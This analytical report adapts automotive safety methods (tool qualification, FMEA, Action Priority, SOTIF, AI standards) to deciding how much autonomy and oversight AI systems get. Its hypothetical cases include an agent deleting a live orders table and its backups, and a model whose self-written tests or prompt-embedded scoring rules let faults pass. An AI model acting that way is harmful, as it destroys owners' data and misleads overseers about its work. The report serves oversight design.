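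An AI assistant that generates code can introduce a fault into the brakes, so its low tool confidence level depends entirely on the tests. "Fully tested" also needs a definition, because tests can run every line of a program without checking that its output is correct, and they can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the team isn't sure how many faults its tests catch, TD2 or TD3 is a more appropriate rating than TD1.

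The tests get the highest level even though they never go into the car. Slotosch and colleagues describe the same problem with a compiler. If the compiler damages the product's code, the tests will very likely reveal the error, but if it damages the test program, a faulty product may pass.

Using one model to write both the code and the tests is worse still. If 20 of 1,000 generated functions contain a fault and independent tests catch 95 per cent of them, one fault remains. But if the same model also writes the tests, it may misread a requirement in the same way both times. If half of the faults come from such misreadings, those ten pass because the tests expect the wrong behaviour. Even if the tests catch 95 per cent of the other ten, 10 or 11 faults remain in total.

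To improve the detection rating for the tests, engineers can plant faults in the code and count how many the tests find. They should also compare the expected results with the requirements, since a planted fault won't reveal a requirement that the model misread.

### Qualifying a tool that varies and changes

A compiler with the same settings should produce the same output each time, so one test normally settles one case. A language model's output may vary between runs. If it gets a particular function right in 95 per cent of runs, a validation suite that tries the function once will usually pass it. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a presentation to safety-critical software engineers, Charrier (2026) says that such probabilistic results don't really fit the predictability that qualification requires.

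Updates make every method harder to apply. Confidence from use requires an unchanged tool, evaluating the supplier's process requires a new audit for each version, and validation must be repeated. TÜV SÜD warned in 2013 that tools change often and that no automotive tool yet fully complied with ISO 26262. Language models make the problem much worse because their suppliers may update them without notice and a carmaker can hardly audit how they were trained.

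According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), the user of a tool, here the carmaker, is fully responsible for qualifying it, and each qualification applies to one specific application. A supplier's certificate for an AI model would therefore not be enough to show that a team can rely on the model to write brake tests.

Most proposals check the model's output instead of qualifying the model. Variation in that output then matters less, because code an engineer has accepted stays the same even if the model would write something different next time. Slotosch (2025) goes furthest in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposing AI tools for design, coding, testing and review, with conventional programs checking their output and very few human interventions. He describes the idea as mainly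 theoretical.

*AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) proposes generating structured models of the software as a step between requirements and code. Programs can then check these models for consistency and for links to the requirements, which is harder if the AI generates code directly from text.

Others keep the decision with an engineer. Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future* describes an assistant that proposes fixes for violations of MISRA, a set of coding rules for safety-critical software. Engineers accept or reject the proposals, and the assistant never changes code itself. In a trial it resolved 81.5 per cent of violations. That is a useful saving, but code that follows every MISRA rule can still apply the wrong brake pressure.

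Charrier likewise wants a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. But human review takes considerable effort. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 26 per cent of practitioners reported difficulty reviewing and validating AI output, while only about 4 per cent reported unreliable and inconsistent results.

In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier by building a coding assistant for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. Developers can run the verifier at any time, on their own code as well as the model's, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". In a two-week pilot with nine developers, the verifier was the most used of the three tools.

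Controlling when a check runs doesn't make the check independent. The model's prompt contains the same rules that the evaluation later uses to score its code. The checkers look for patterns in the text, so they exclude rules that require understanding what the code does. Generated C code scored better than the engineers' production code, which Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute to the checkers' scoring criteria rather than to better quality. Such a checker alone would be weak support for TD1.

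The assistant can also run on Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights are public. A company can keep a fixed copy of such a model, which prevents unannounced updates but not variation between runs.

LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises determining the TCL separately for each AI workflow instead of assuming TCL1. This is good advice because a team can easily list an engineer's review in the detection column, even though it is hard to prove that the review catches errors without planting some to test it.

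### The FZI framework

A simpler scheme comes from the FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Karlsruhe. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, rate each use of a language model by autonomy and impact. Autonomy has four levels, inspired by the levels of driving automation:

- **0, assisted:** the model improves what the user gives it.
- **1, guided:** the model contributes ideas of its own, and a person approves each one.
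- **2, supervised:** the model carries out defined tasks while a person monitors it.
- **3, fully automated:** the model acts, or people use its output, without any review.

Impact is low if errors have minimal or reversible consequences, medium if they can spread into later steps, and high if the output directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or involves sensitive data. A matrix of the two dimensions gives one of four risk levels:

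| Risk | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Apply normal quality management, with a person checking plausibility |
| Low | Monitor continuously, and preferably have the system explain its output |
| Medium | Validate before deployment, and have a person confirm each result |
| High | Validate comprehensively, provide a fallback and build a structured safety argument |

One of the two worked examples is a program that checks engineering requirements and suggests better wording. An engineer approves every change, so autonomy is 1. A bad change could affect later development, so impact is medium, and the resulting risk is low. The other program decides whether a law applies to a situation the user describes. Impact is high because a wrong answer could lead to a breach of the law. Autonomy is 3 even though a person reads the answer, because users without legal training can't tell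 whether it is right.

The legal example handles human review well, but the requirements example is too optimistic about it. Otten and colleagues assume that the engineer will detect problems immediately, but supervisors in driving studies often reacted too late or not at all. An engineer could easily approve a fluent rewording that drops "under all operating conditions" from a braking requirement.

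Otten and colleagues relate impact to severity in ISO 26262, autonomy to controllability, and exposure to how often and how widely people use the model. Their impact scale also includes propagation and reversibility, so a team can't tell from a "medium" rating which of the three is the problem. The framework has no separate rating for detection. It gives deriving test cases as an example of medium risk, but the same work is TCL3 under ISO 26262's tool rules if nothing checks the tests.

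The framework is quick to use and covers work outside safety-related development, so it could serve as a first filter for a company with hundreds of AI uses. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs validation.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Engineers could also give the hazard analysis itself to a language model. *SAFARI* tests this on 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all involving the same fault, in which a car produces drive force or torque without a command. The road, weather, speeds, distances and people nearby vary. Certified safety engineers produced the original analyses.

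In the first task, a model describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. In the second, it rates exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the ASIL, and proposes a safety goal and the time available before the fault causes harm. The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 cases. They gave each model three solved examples and tested it both answering directly and writing out its reasoning first.

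Models were good at naming who was at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. The best score for the hazardous event was 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models generally do well at that step.

The ratings in the second task were also poor. The table uses macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often a model is right when it assigns a class with the share of that class's true cases it finds. Every class counts equally, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. For comparison, the researchers wrote a few simple rules, such as rating severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

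| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Model set-ups that the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

The crude rule for controllability assigns C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a set safe distance, and C0 otherwise. It is therefore wrong on every C1 or C3 case, but it still beat most of the language models.

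Asking models to write out their reasoning generally improved their time estimates but made the ratings less safe. Without written reasoning, the models wrongly gave QM, meaning no ASIL, in 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. With it, they did so in 41 per cent. Some models' overall accuracy still rose, presumably because QM was the most common correct answer, so a company that looked only at accuracy could choose the more dangerous set-up.

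The researchers found two recurrent errors, one of which was leaving out context. In one case, a car travelling at 40 km/h is 33 metres behind another travelling at 20 km/h. The experts described unintended drive force on a downhill road and gave the distance. The model described sudden acceleration on a straight road and left out the distance. The printed scenario includes the distance but not the slope, so omitting the slope may not have been the model's error.

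That distance determines how long the driver has to react. At constant speeds, the cars would collide after about 5.9 seconds. If the fault accelerates the rear car at 2 metres per second squared, they collide after about 3.6 seconds. A reviewer who reads only the model's description can't work out either figure.

The other recurrent error was misjudging controllability, as in the case of the crossing pedestrian. At severity S3 and exposure E4, each step up in controllability class raises the ASIL by one letter, from B at C1 to D at C3, so the model's mistake would have made development much stricter than necessary.

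The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a model chooses C1 when the correct class is C3, a hazard that needs ASIL D gets only ASIL B. For a hazard rated S2 and E3, choosing C1 instead of C2 lowers the rating from ASIL A to QM. The wrong class could also weaken the checks on the software that tests the brakes, because validation of a TCL3 tool is highly recommended at ASIL D but only recommended at ASIL B.

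*SAFARI* covers only one type of malfunction, so models may do better or worse on others. Even so, its results do not support letting a model assign an ASIL without an expert.

### Drafting an FMEA

FMEAs are an obvious target for automation because they take so much expert time. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) also lists subjectivity, inconsistent terminology and hard-to-reuse documents as problems with the method. A model could help with the last two by using the same terms throughout.

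Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave language models diagrams of automotive systems. The models identified the components and signals, then filled in a complete worksheet. The researchers compared the results with expert-validated answers. Accuracy was 92 per cent for extracting signals and categorising components, and between 70 and 90 per cent for the severity, occurrence and detection ratings.

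These figures are much higher than *SAFARI*'s, but the two sets aren't comparable because they use different metrics (accuracy and macro-F1) and different tasks. A row is correct only if all three ratings are correct. If each rating is correct 70 to 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, 34 to 73 per cent of rows are correct.

Poor diagrams reduced the quality of the drafts, and the models couldn't reliably devise new ways to detect failures. The second weakness matters because a new check is often the most useful result of an FMEA. A model may suggest "review by an engineer" in every row, which doesn't make any failure easier to notice.

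A model that drafts an FMEA is a TI2 tool if engineers rely on the worksheet, because a missing failure mode can leave a hazard without a safeguard. The reviewer can correct a bad rating but may not notice a missing row. Detection of missing rows is therefore TD3 unless the team has another way to find them, such as listing failure modes itself before opening the draft.

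## Turning the ratings into a decision

After the worksheet is filled in, a manager still has to decide whether the AI system may do the task and who has to check its work. In traditional FMEA, teams multiply the ratings for each failure mode and start with the one that has the largest product.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

Severity, occurrence and detection ratings are ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nothing in the scale makes it three times as bad. The RPN treats it as if it were:

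| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |

Failure B ranks first, although it is a nuisance and A could injure someone. If the scale's designers had labelled A's severity class 15 instead of 9, A would have scored 60 and ranked first, even though neither failure had changed.

Multiplying the ranks also makes the effect of a one-rank improvement depend on the starting rank. Improving detection from 2 to 1 halves the RPN, while improving it from 10 to 9 reduces it by only a tenth. The 1,000 possible combinations yield only 120 different products. Twenty-four combinations give 60, among them a rare disaster that the tests usually catch (10 × 3 × 2) and a trivial fault that nobody would notice (2 × 3 × 10).

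Multiplying the ratings also magnifies small disagreements. A team that rates a failure 5 on all three scales gets 125, while a team that rates it 6 on all three gets 216. If the company acts on anything above 150, it will address the failure only if it uses the second team's ratings.

Multiplication works well when the factors are measured quantities. The £2 expected loss per invoice came from an error rate, a miss rate and a sum of money, so doubling any of them doubles the loss. ISO 26262's rule of adding class numbers is also easier to defend than the RPN. By the usual figures, each step in exposure or controllability is roughly a tenfold change, so adding the class numbers amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. FMEA's three scales don't share a common step size.

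### Action Priority

The 2019 handbook from the car industry groups AIAG and VDA replaces the RPN with Action Priority. The team looks up its three ratings in a table and gets high, medium or low. At high, it must improve the controls or document why the present ones are enough. At medium it should do so, and at low it may. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. These are the results for a severity of 9 or 10:

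| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |

Failures A and B both get a low Action Priority, which removes the false ranking but gives the team no reason to start with the dangerous one. If Ford's old steering ratings carry over to the new scales, total loss of steering through corrosion (10, 3, 3) gets a low priority, below the medium priority for steering that drifts (6, 7, 8). This is defensible because Action Priority measures the need for new controls and Ford already tested for corrosion, but it depends on the occurrence and detection ratings of 3 being accurate.

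Small differences in a rating can also change the table's result. At severity 10 and occurrence 3, a detection rating of 4 gives low, 5 gives medium and 7 gives high, so a modest disagreement about a test can move a potentially fatal failure from low to high.

Action Priority rates even the worst failure as low priority if its occurrence rating is 1, however poor the checks are. This is a particular problem for AI tasks because no trial of practical size could justify that occurrence rating for a language model. Even 300 runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Action Priority also does not account for reversibility.

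### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many companies use a simpler tool, a coloured grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A grid might split probability at 50 per cent and loss at £5,000, and rate a failure low if it falls below both lines, high if above both, and medium otherwise.

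| Failure | Probability | Loss | Grid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in a reminder | 65% | £1,000 | Medium | £650 |
| Wrong quantity in an order | 40% | £3,500 | Low | £1,400 |

The figures are invented, but they follow one of Cox's constructions, in which every risk rated medium on the grid is smaller than every risk rated low. This can happen when more severe failures tend to be less likely. Using the grid is then worse than picking at random. AI tasks may well have this pattern, as most agent failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

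Cox also calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. A company that has real estimates of probability and loss should therefore use them directly. If it has only ranks, a table that assigns an action to each combination is safer than one meant to put the risks in order.

### How far separate teams agree

All these methods assume that another team would fill in the worksheet in much the same way. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber tested this at a British hospital trust. Two groups of staff separately carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Only 17 per cent of the failures they identified appeared on both lists, and the groups also scored failures differently.

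Two groups are too few to predict how much other groups would overlap. But the result suggests that arguing over whether a failure deserves a 6 or a 7 may be a smaller problem than leaving failures off the sheet, so that they never get rated.

A company can turn this weakness to some use by having two teams list failures separately before they meet. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch, and the same formula works roughly here:

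total failures ≈ (first list × second list) / failures on both lists

If each team lists 20 failures and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 8, or 50. Together the teams have found 32, so about 18 are still missing. The formula assumes that the teams search independently. Colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true total is probably higher.

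It helps if team members write down their ratings before discussing them. The team can then work out the decision twice, once with the most lenient ratings and once with the strictest. If the decision is the same, the team doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. If it changes, the team knows which rating is worth collecting evidence for.

### Rules published for AI tasks

Programmers have already adapted FMEA's three questions to AI. Birgitta Böckeler, of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, writes in *I still care about the code* (2025) that she reviews AI-written code according to how bad an error would be, how likely it is and whether she would catch it. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) gives project teams a lookup table for deciding how much to delegate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent on twelve dimensions.

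The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers similar topics. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, sets an agent's freedom separately from its ability. Ghanem, and Tomašev and colleagues, also include decision criteria in their work on oversight and delegation.

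| Rule | Inputs | How they combine | Output | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böckeler | Impact, probability, detectability | Judgement, with no scale | How closely to review the code | The author's own projects |
| Bara | How well defined the task is, verifiability, consequence of error, demonstrated capability | Lookup table | Tiers 1 to 4, or no AI | An invented scenario |
| Ghanem | Consequence, reversibility, time pressure, verifiability, exposure to attackers | Logical conditions | Highest permitted autonomy | No experiment |
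| Liu and colleagues | Twelve scores from 1 to 3, and an autonomy level | The worst score decides | Tiers 1 to 3, each with controls | Illustrative scores for seven kinds of agent |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Eleven characteristics, including reversibility, verifiability and contextuality | Trade-offs between goals such as cost, quality and privacy | Who does the task, with what freedom and monitoring | A conceptual proposal |
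| IMDA | Scope of actions, reversibility, autonomy and other factors | Judgement | Limits on permissions, and points that need human approval | Feedback from more than 60 companies, and case studies |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability, then risk | Lower the permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable | Levels A1 to A5 | Use on a deployed data-engineering agent |

A controlled comparison with a manager's unaided judgement seems to be missing for all seven.

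Böckeler's test is the quickest, and it is clear at the extremes. Programmer DD's *When Should You Trust AI-Generated Code?* summarises a later essay that describes both extremes. If an error is unlikely, harmless and easy to spot, the programmer can skip the review as long as the program works. If it is likely, harmful and hard to spot, the code needs intensive review and a fallback. The essay's example, in which AI wrote specifications for an old system, rated medium on all three factors. The test can't turn three medium ratings into a decision, but it did point the team to specific remedies, such as running the prompts several times and planning tests to confirm that the new system behaves like the old one.

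Bara's table assigns one of four tiers to each combination of ratings it lists. In Tier 1 the AI only assists a person, in Tier 2 a person reviews everything before delivery, in Tier 3 people check samples, and in Tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits. A well-defined, easily checked task at which the AI has a mature record gets Tier 4 if errors would do little harm and Tier 2 if they would do a lot. The table covers five of the 12 combinations that remain after excluding tasks that rate low on definition or verifiability and AI with no record.

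Bara's worked scenario also departs from the table. It assigns Tier 2 to an update to user documentation, although the nearest row gives Tier 1. It assigns Tier 1 to a script that changes production data, although the nearest row, for high consequences and an "emerging" record, rules out AI. Busy teams will also apply the table loosely if the framework's designer does.

The rules for changing tiers are the best part of Bara's scheme. An AI system moves up only after three, five or eight satisfactory cycles, depending on the tier. It moves down immediately after a critical error, and any team member can order this. The counts are guesses. If each cycle produced a single output, eight perfect cycles would only rule out failure rates above about 31 per cent, so a company should count outputs as well as cycles.

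Ghanem makes reversibility the most important criterion. An AI system may act without supervision only if the action can be undone quickly and automatically, the harm is small, an independent check exists and attackers can't influence the inputs. If the harm is large or the action is irreversible, a person must approve each action, provided there is time. If the result can't be independently verified and either the stakes or the exposure to attackers is high, the system may only advise.

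If there is no time for a person to review an action, the conditions let the system act under a person's watch as long as the action is either reversible or verifiable. They set no limit on consequences, so on their own they could allow a large instant payment that a program has checked. Ghanem's definition of that level limits it to reversible actions with bounded consequences, so a team has to apply both the conditions and the definition.

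Liu and colleagues put an agent in the highest tier if any dimension scores 3, on the principle that no number of low risks should offset a high one. They also calculate an average score, but it never changes the tier, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or higher, which already puts the agent in at least the middle tier.

A worst-score rule gets stricter with every added dimension. If each of the twelve dimensions had an independent 10 per cent chance of scoring 3, 72 per cent of agents would land in the highest tier. Four of the seven example agents are in that tier, and none is in the lowest. Even a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions gets the middle tier, because it retains session memory and has access to confidential code. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule may seem restrictive and that scoring is subjective. For example, they give a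 transaction agent that executes purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, although full authority over transactions scores 3 in their rubric. Correcting this score would move the agent from the middle tier to the highest.

The other proposals are more useful for preparing a decision than for making it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until someone can verify the result of each part. They would exempt short, low-stakes tasks whose outcome is fairly certain, because the paperwork would take more effort than the task is worth. IMDA calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for monitoring how often and how fast reviewers override the agent.

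Zheng and colleagues first establish the most the agent can do, then lower its permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high with a person in full control, the company has to redesign the application. They take their definition of acceptable risk from ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires, so another company would need its own. Establishing capability before setting autonomy is still a good order, because the company then doesn't treat an impressive demonstration as evidence of how much freedom the agent should have.

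### Three tasks

The following ratings are illustrative, and each applies to one failure. They use the severity classes and the four five-level scales for propagation, context, observability and reversibility.

**Meeting summary.** An AI system summarises an internal planning meeting and posts the result on the team's page. The summary lists a budget as approved when the team had only postponed discussing it.

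An AI system answers suppliers' emails about purchases for a small firm and is allowed to accept their quotes. It accepts a quote for 1,000 units instead of 100, and the firm would have to borrow to pay for the £45,000 order.

**Database changes.** An agent carries out engineers' change requests on an online shop's live database. It deletes the table of customer orders, and its permissions also let it delete the backups.

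| | Meeting summary | Purchase emails | Database changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: a minor decision goes wrong | S2: the firm has to borrow | S3: the shop could fail |
| Propagation | 3: the whole team reads it | 4: the supplier receives it | 3: billing and delivery use the table |
| Context | 2: parts of the recording are inaudible | 5: outsiders write the emails, and nothing confirms them | 1: requests are current, and only staff can write them |
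| Observability | 4: the recording exists, but nobody checks it | 4: order confirmations go to an unread mailbox | 1: the shop's website stops at once |
| Reversibility | 3: a correction repairs most of the harm | 4: the supplier must agree to cancel | 5: the backups may be gone too |

Multiplying the ratings requires a number for each severity level. S0 can't be zero, because every S0 failure would then have a product of zero. Here S0 to S3 count as 1 to 4, though any numbering would be arbitrary. The largest possible product is 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 2,500.

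The worst-rating rule works like the one in ARC. A failure is rated high if it is S3 or any of the four questions is at level 4 or 5. It is medium if the worst rating is S2 or level 3, and low otherwise.

The decision table is a proposal for these scales. The first row that fits applies.

| If the failure is | Then |
|---|---|
| S3, with reversibility at 4 or 5 | **Withhold:** the system may propose the action, but a person carries it out |
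| S2 or S3, with any of the four questions at 4 or 5 | **Approve:** a person checks each action against an independent source before it takes effect |
| Any other S2 or S3, or S1 with observability and reversibility both at 4 or 5 | **Monitor:** the system acts, and someone checks every result the same day |
| Anything else | **Sample:** the system acts, and someone checks a few results |

The three methods give quite different answers:

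| Task | Product | Worst rating | Decision table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 144 | High | Sample |
| Purchase emails | 3 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 960 | High | Approve |
| Database changes | 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 5 = 60 | High | Withhold |

Multiplying the ratings makes a wrong line in a meeting summary more than twice as urgent as the loss of every customer order. The database's product is small because its context and observability ratings are both 1, but noticing the loss immediately doesn't restore the orders.

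The worst-rating rule avoids that mistake, but it puts the meeting summary in the same class as the other two only because nobody checks the recording. A manager who gets a "high" rating for everything will soon ignore it.

The decision table puts the tasks in a sensible order, partly because it was drawn up with that order in mind. A small disagreement between raters can still change the result. If one rater thinks the firm could pay £45,000 out of ordinary income, the purchase emails become S1 and the result drops from "approve" to "monitor". The firm's accountant can settle that question in a few minutes, and the stricter result should stand until then.

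Most of the published rules would put a person in charge of the database deletion. Because the deletion is irreversible, IMDA wants a person to approve it, and it would fall in the highest ARC tier. The rules differ more on the summary. If the summary is moderately well defined and checkable and the AI has an established record, Bara's table requires a full review before posting. Under Ghanem's criteria, if an error would be mild and correctable and no attacker is involved, the system could probably post the summary and a person could check samples afterwards.

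### The same tasks with one control each

Suppose the company adds one control to each task. The meeting's chair confirms the list of decisions before the summary is posted. In a test on old summaries, the chair catches most of the errors that colleagues planted. A buyer checks each purchase email against the approved purchase request before sending it, and catches all 30 planted errors in a test beforehand. Engineers put the database backups where the agent can't access them, and show on a copy of the system that they can restore the orders, losing a few hours' work.

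| Task | Ratings that change | Product | Worst rating | Decision table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | Propagation 3 to 1, observability 4 to 3 | 144 to 36 | High to medium | Still sample |
| Purchase emails | Propagation 4 to 1, observability 4 to 2 | 960 to 120 | Still high | Still approve, which the buyer now does |
| Database changes | Reversibility 5 to 2 | 60 to 24 | Still high | Withhold to monitor |

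Under the worst-rating rule, the two controls that matter most don't lower the overall ratings. The purchase emails keep their high rating because outsiders still write what the system reads, and the database changes keep theirs because severity doesn't depend on the backup. If a company used this rule alone, its engineers might reasonably see little reason for the backup.

Under Ghanem's criteria, the buyer's check does allow the system to do more. Before the check was added, the system took instructions from outsiders and nothing independent verified its replies, so it should only have given advice. Now that the purchase request provides an independent source to check against, the system may prepare a reply and send it once the buyer approves. A spending cap would be harder to enforce on replies than on payments, because a program can read the amount of a payment but may not recognise a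 promise to buy in ordinary prose.

For the meeting summary, the control reduces the product by three-quarters but doesn't change the decision. Judging whether it is still worth having requires counts rather than ranks. If the chair spends three minutes on each of 200 summaries a year, the check takes ten hours. If one summary in 50 reports a false decision and the chair catches 80 per cent of them, the check prevents about three errors a year, at roughly three hours each. That is time well spent if the team relies on these summaries to decide how to spend its budget, but not if it hardly reads them.

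It would be dangerous to end the assessment at the "monitor" result for the database, because that result is for deletion, a failure that everyone notices. Suppose the agent instead writes the wrong delivery address for 2 per cent of customers. The website keeps running, and every later order from those customers copies the wrong address. Customers begin to complain after three weeks, but the company keeps its backups for only two weeks, so it can no longer restore the correct addresses from them.

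This failure might rate S2, with propagation at 5, context at 1, observability at 5 and reversibility at 4. The table gives "approve", and the new backup doesn't change that, because by the time someone needs the old addresses, it no longer holds them. A task should take the strictest result among its failures, so the engineers have to approve each database change after all.

Before an AI agent makes a change, a separate program could count the records that the change would alter and show the number next to the engineer's original request for comparison. If the request concerns 12 customers and the count is 4,000, the engineer can reject the change without understanding the agent's code.

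## Where the methods fit learned systems poorly

Engineers developed the ratings behind the decision table for parts such as brakes, pumps and wiring. Learned systems get their behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules, and they violate several assumptions that hold for those parts, including a stable failure rate.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe. But if the camera software in an automatic braking system doesn't recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at dusk, the car may kill the pedestrian even though every component is working exactly as its engineers built it.

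ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the SOTIF standard, covers such cases. In its terms, the underlying weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that turns it into dangerous behaviour is a triggering condition. Here the insufficiency is poor recognition of unusual outlines, and the triggering condition is the bicycle at dusk. An insufficiency can also lie in the specification, if nobody stated what the system should do. The standard mentions machine learning as an area where these problems are particularly relevant.

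The same terms work for the invoice task:

| Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: the model can't reliably read faint digits | A supplier's printer runs low on ink | A payment to the wrong account |
| Specification: nobody said which of two records to use | Two suppliers merge | A payment to a closed account |
| Specification: nobody mentioned credit notes | A supplier sends one that looks like an invoice | The company pays money that it is owed |

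ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, but the remedies differ. An engineer can fix a short circuit by restoring the design, but a model that misreads faint digits has no correct version to restore. The company has to improve the system, restrict what it does or hand the difficult cases to a person. For example, it could buy a better scanner, refuse faint scans or send them to the clerk.

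SOTIF also assesses risk differently from ISO 26262. When Abbaspour and colleagues rated hands-off driving under ISO 26262, the low exposure rating of E2 lowered the result to QM. Under SOTIF, any hazard with severity and controllability above 0 requires further assessment of the remaining risk, even if the situation is uncommon.

They then wrote example requirements for the software that decides whether a road is suitable. It must be right at least 99 per cent of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a classification, the second limit is far stricter than the first, which would allow 1,800 errors in the 180,000 updates made over ten hours. Even the stricter limit allows an error every 1,000 km at 100 km/h, while their example safety target allows one undesired event per million kilometres.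 At most one error in 1,000 may therefore lead to such an event, and the team needs evidence for that ratio too.

The hardest part of SOTIF is dealing with conditions that nobody has thought of. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low chance of meeting unknown, unsafe ones. An invoice team can estimate part of this chance with a formula from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate:

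P(next case is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once / cases seen

Suppose the team sorts 1,000 invoices by layout, language and scan quality, and 12 kinds turn up only once. About 1.2 per cent of future invoices will then be of a kind the team has never seen, which is two or three a week if the company receives 200. Most will probably cause no trouble, but the figure shows how much the trial left out. The estimate becomes useless if the company takes on a new group of suppliers.

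SOTIF leaves attacks to a separate security standard, so it wouldn't cover hidden instructions in a fraudster's invoice. ISO has listed SOTIF as due for revision since October 2025, so it may change soon.

### Standards written for AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both ISO 26262 and SOTIF to AI components in vehicles. It covers some components that SOTIF doesn't, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but doesn't need to interpret its surroundings. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems and a procedure for managing training data. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it also requires new approval for any modified AI system before it goes back into use.

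ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the older standards and offers no new way to rate risk. ISO explains that AI applications are too varied, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements. Each project instead has to build an assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI component is safe enough. This is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but two companies could follow the document and produce evidence of very different quality.

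Outside the car industry, the main reference is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI. The last arrangement is the most useful for the invoice task, where an ordinary program could block any payment to an account outside the supplier database.

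A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the work is needed because existing general functional safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI. The requirements part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, became a registered project in May 2024. The examples part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, reached the committee-draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, says companies will have to use the new requirements together with existing safety standards.

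### Functions that nobody can fully specify

An FMEA team lists the ways a component might fail to do its job, such as a steering linkage failing to turn the wheels. The team has no finite list to work through for a general-purpose language model, because the model is supposed to do whatever its user asks.

*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) describes the mismatch in more detail. FMEA analyses distinct failures, but a model's performance can decline gradually. FMEA also needs traceable causes, which are hard to find when millions of numbers interact inside a model. Finally, it relies on stable behaviour, but a model's response to an input can depend on earlier inputs.

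Gradual decline is less of a problem when the team rates a task instead of a model. The model may read digits less reliably as scans get fainter, but the account number on a draft is still either right or wrong. Identifying causes is a more serious problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains that developers fit a model's internal structure to data, so they have no complete blueprint of its logic. The team will therefore have to leave the cause column empty for some errors.

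A team can't list everything that might go wrong inside a model, and the best remedy is to narrow the task so that it can list every way the output might be wrong. Suppose the invoice system can fill in only the supplier number, invoice number, amount and account number in each draft, and a program rejects anything else. Each of the four fields can be wrong or blank, and a draft can be missing or duplicated, which makes ten failure modes. An error with a cause that nobody anticipated still has to appear as one or more of these ten.

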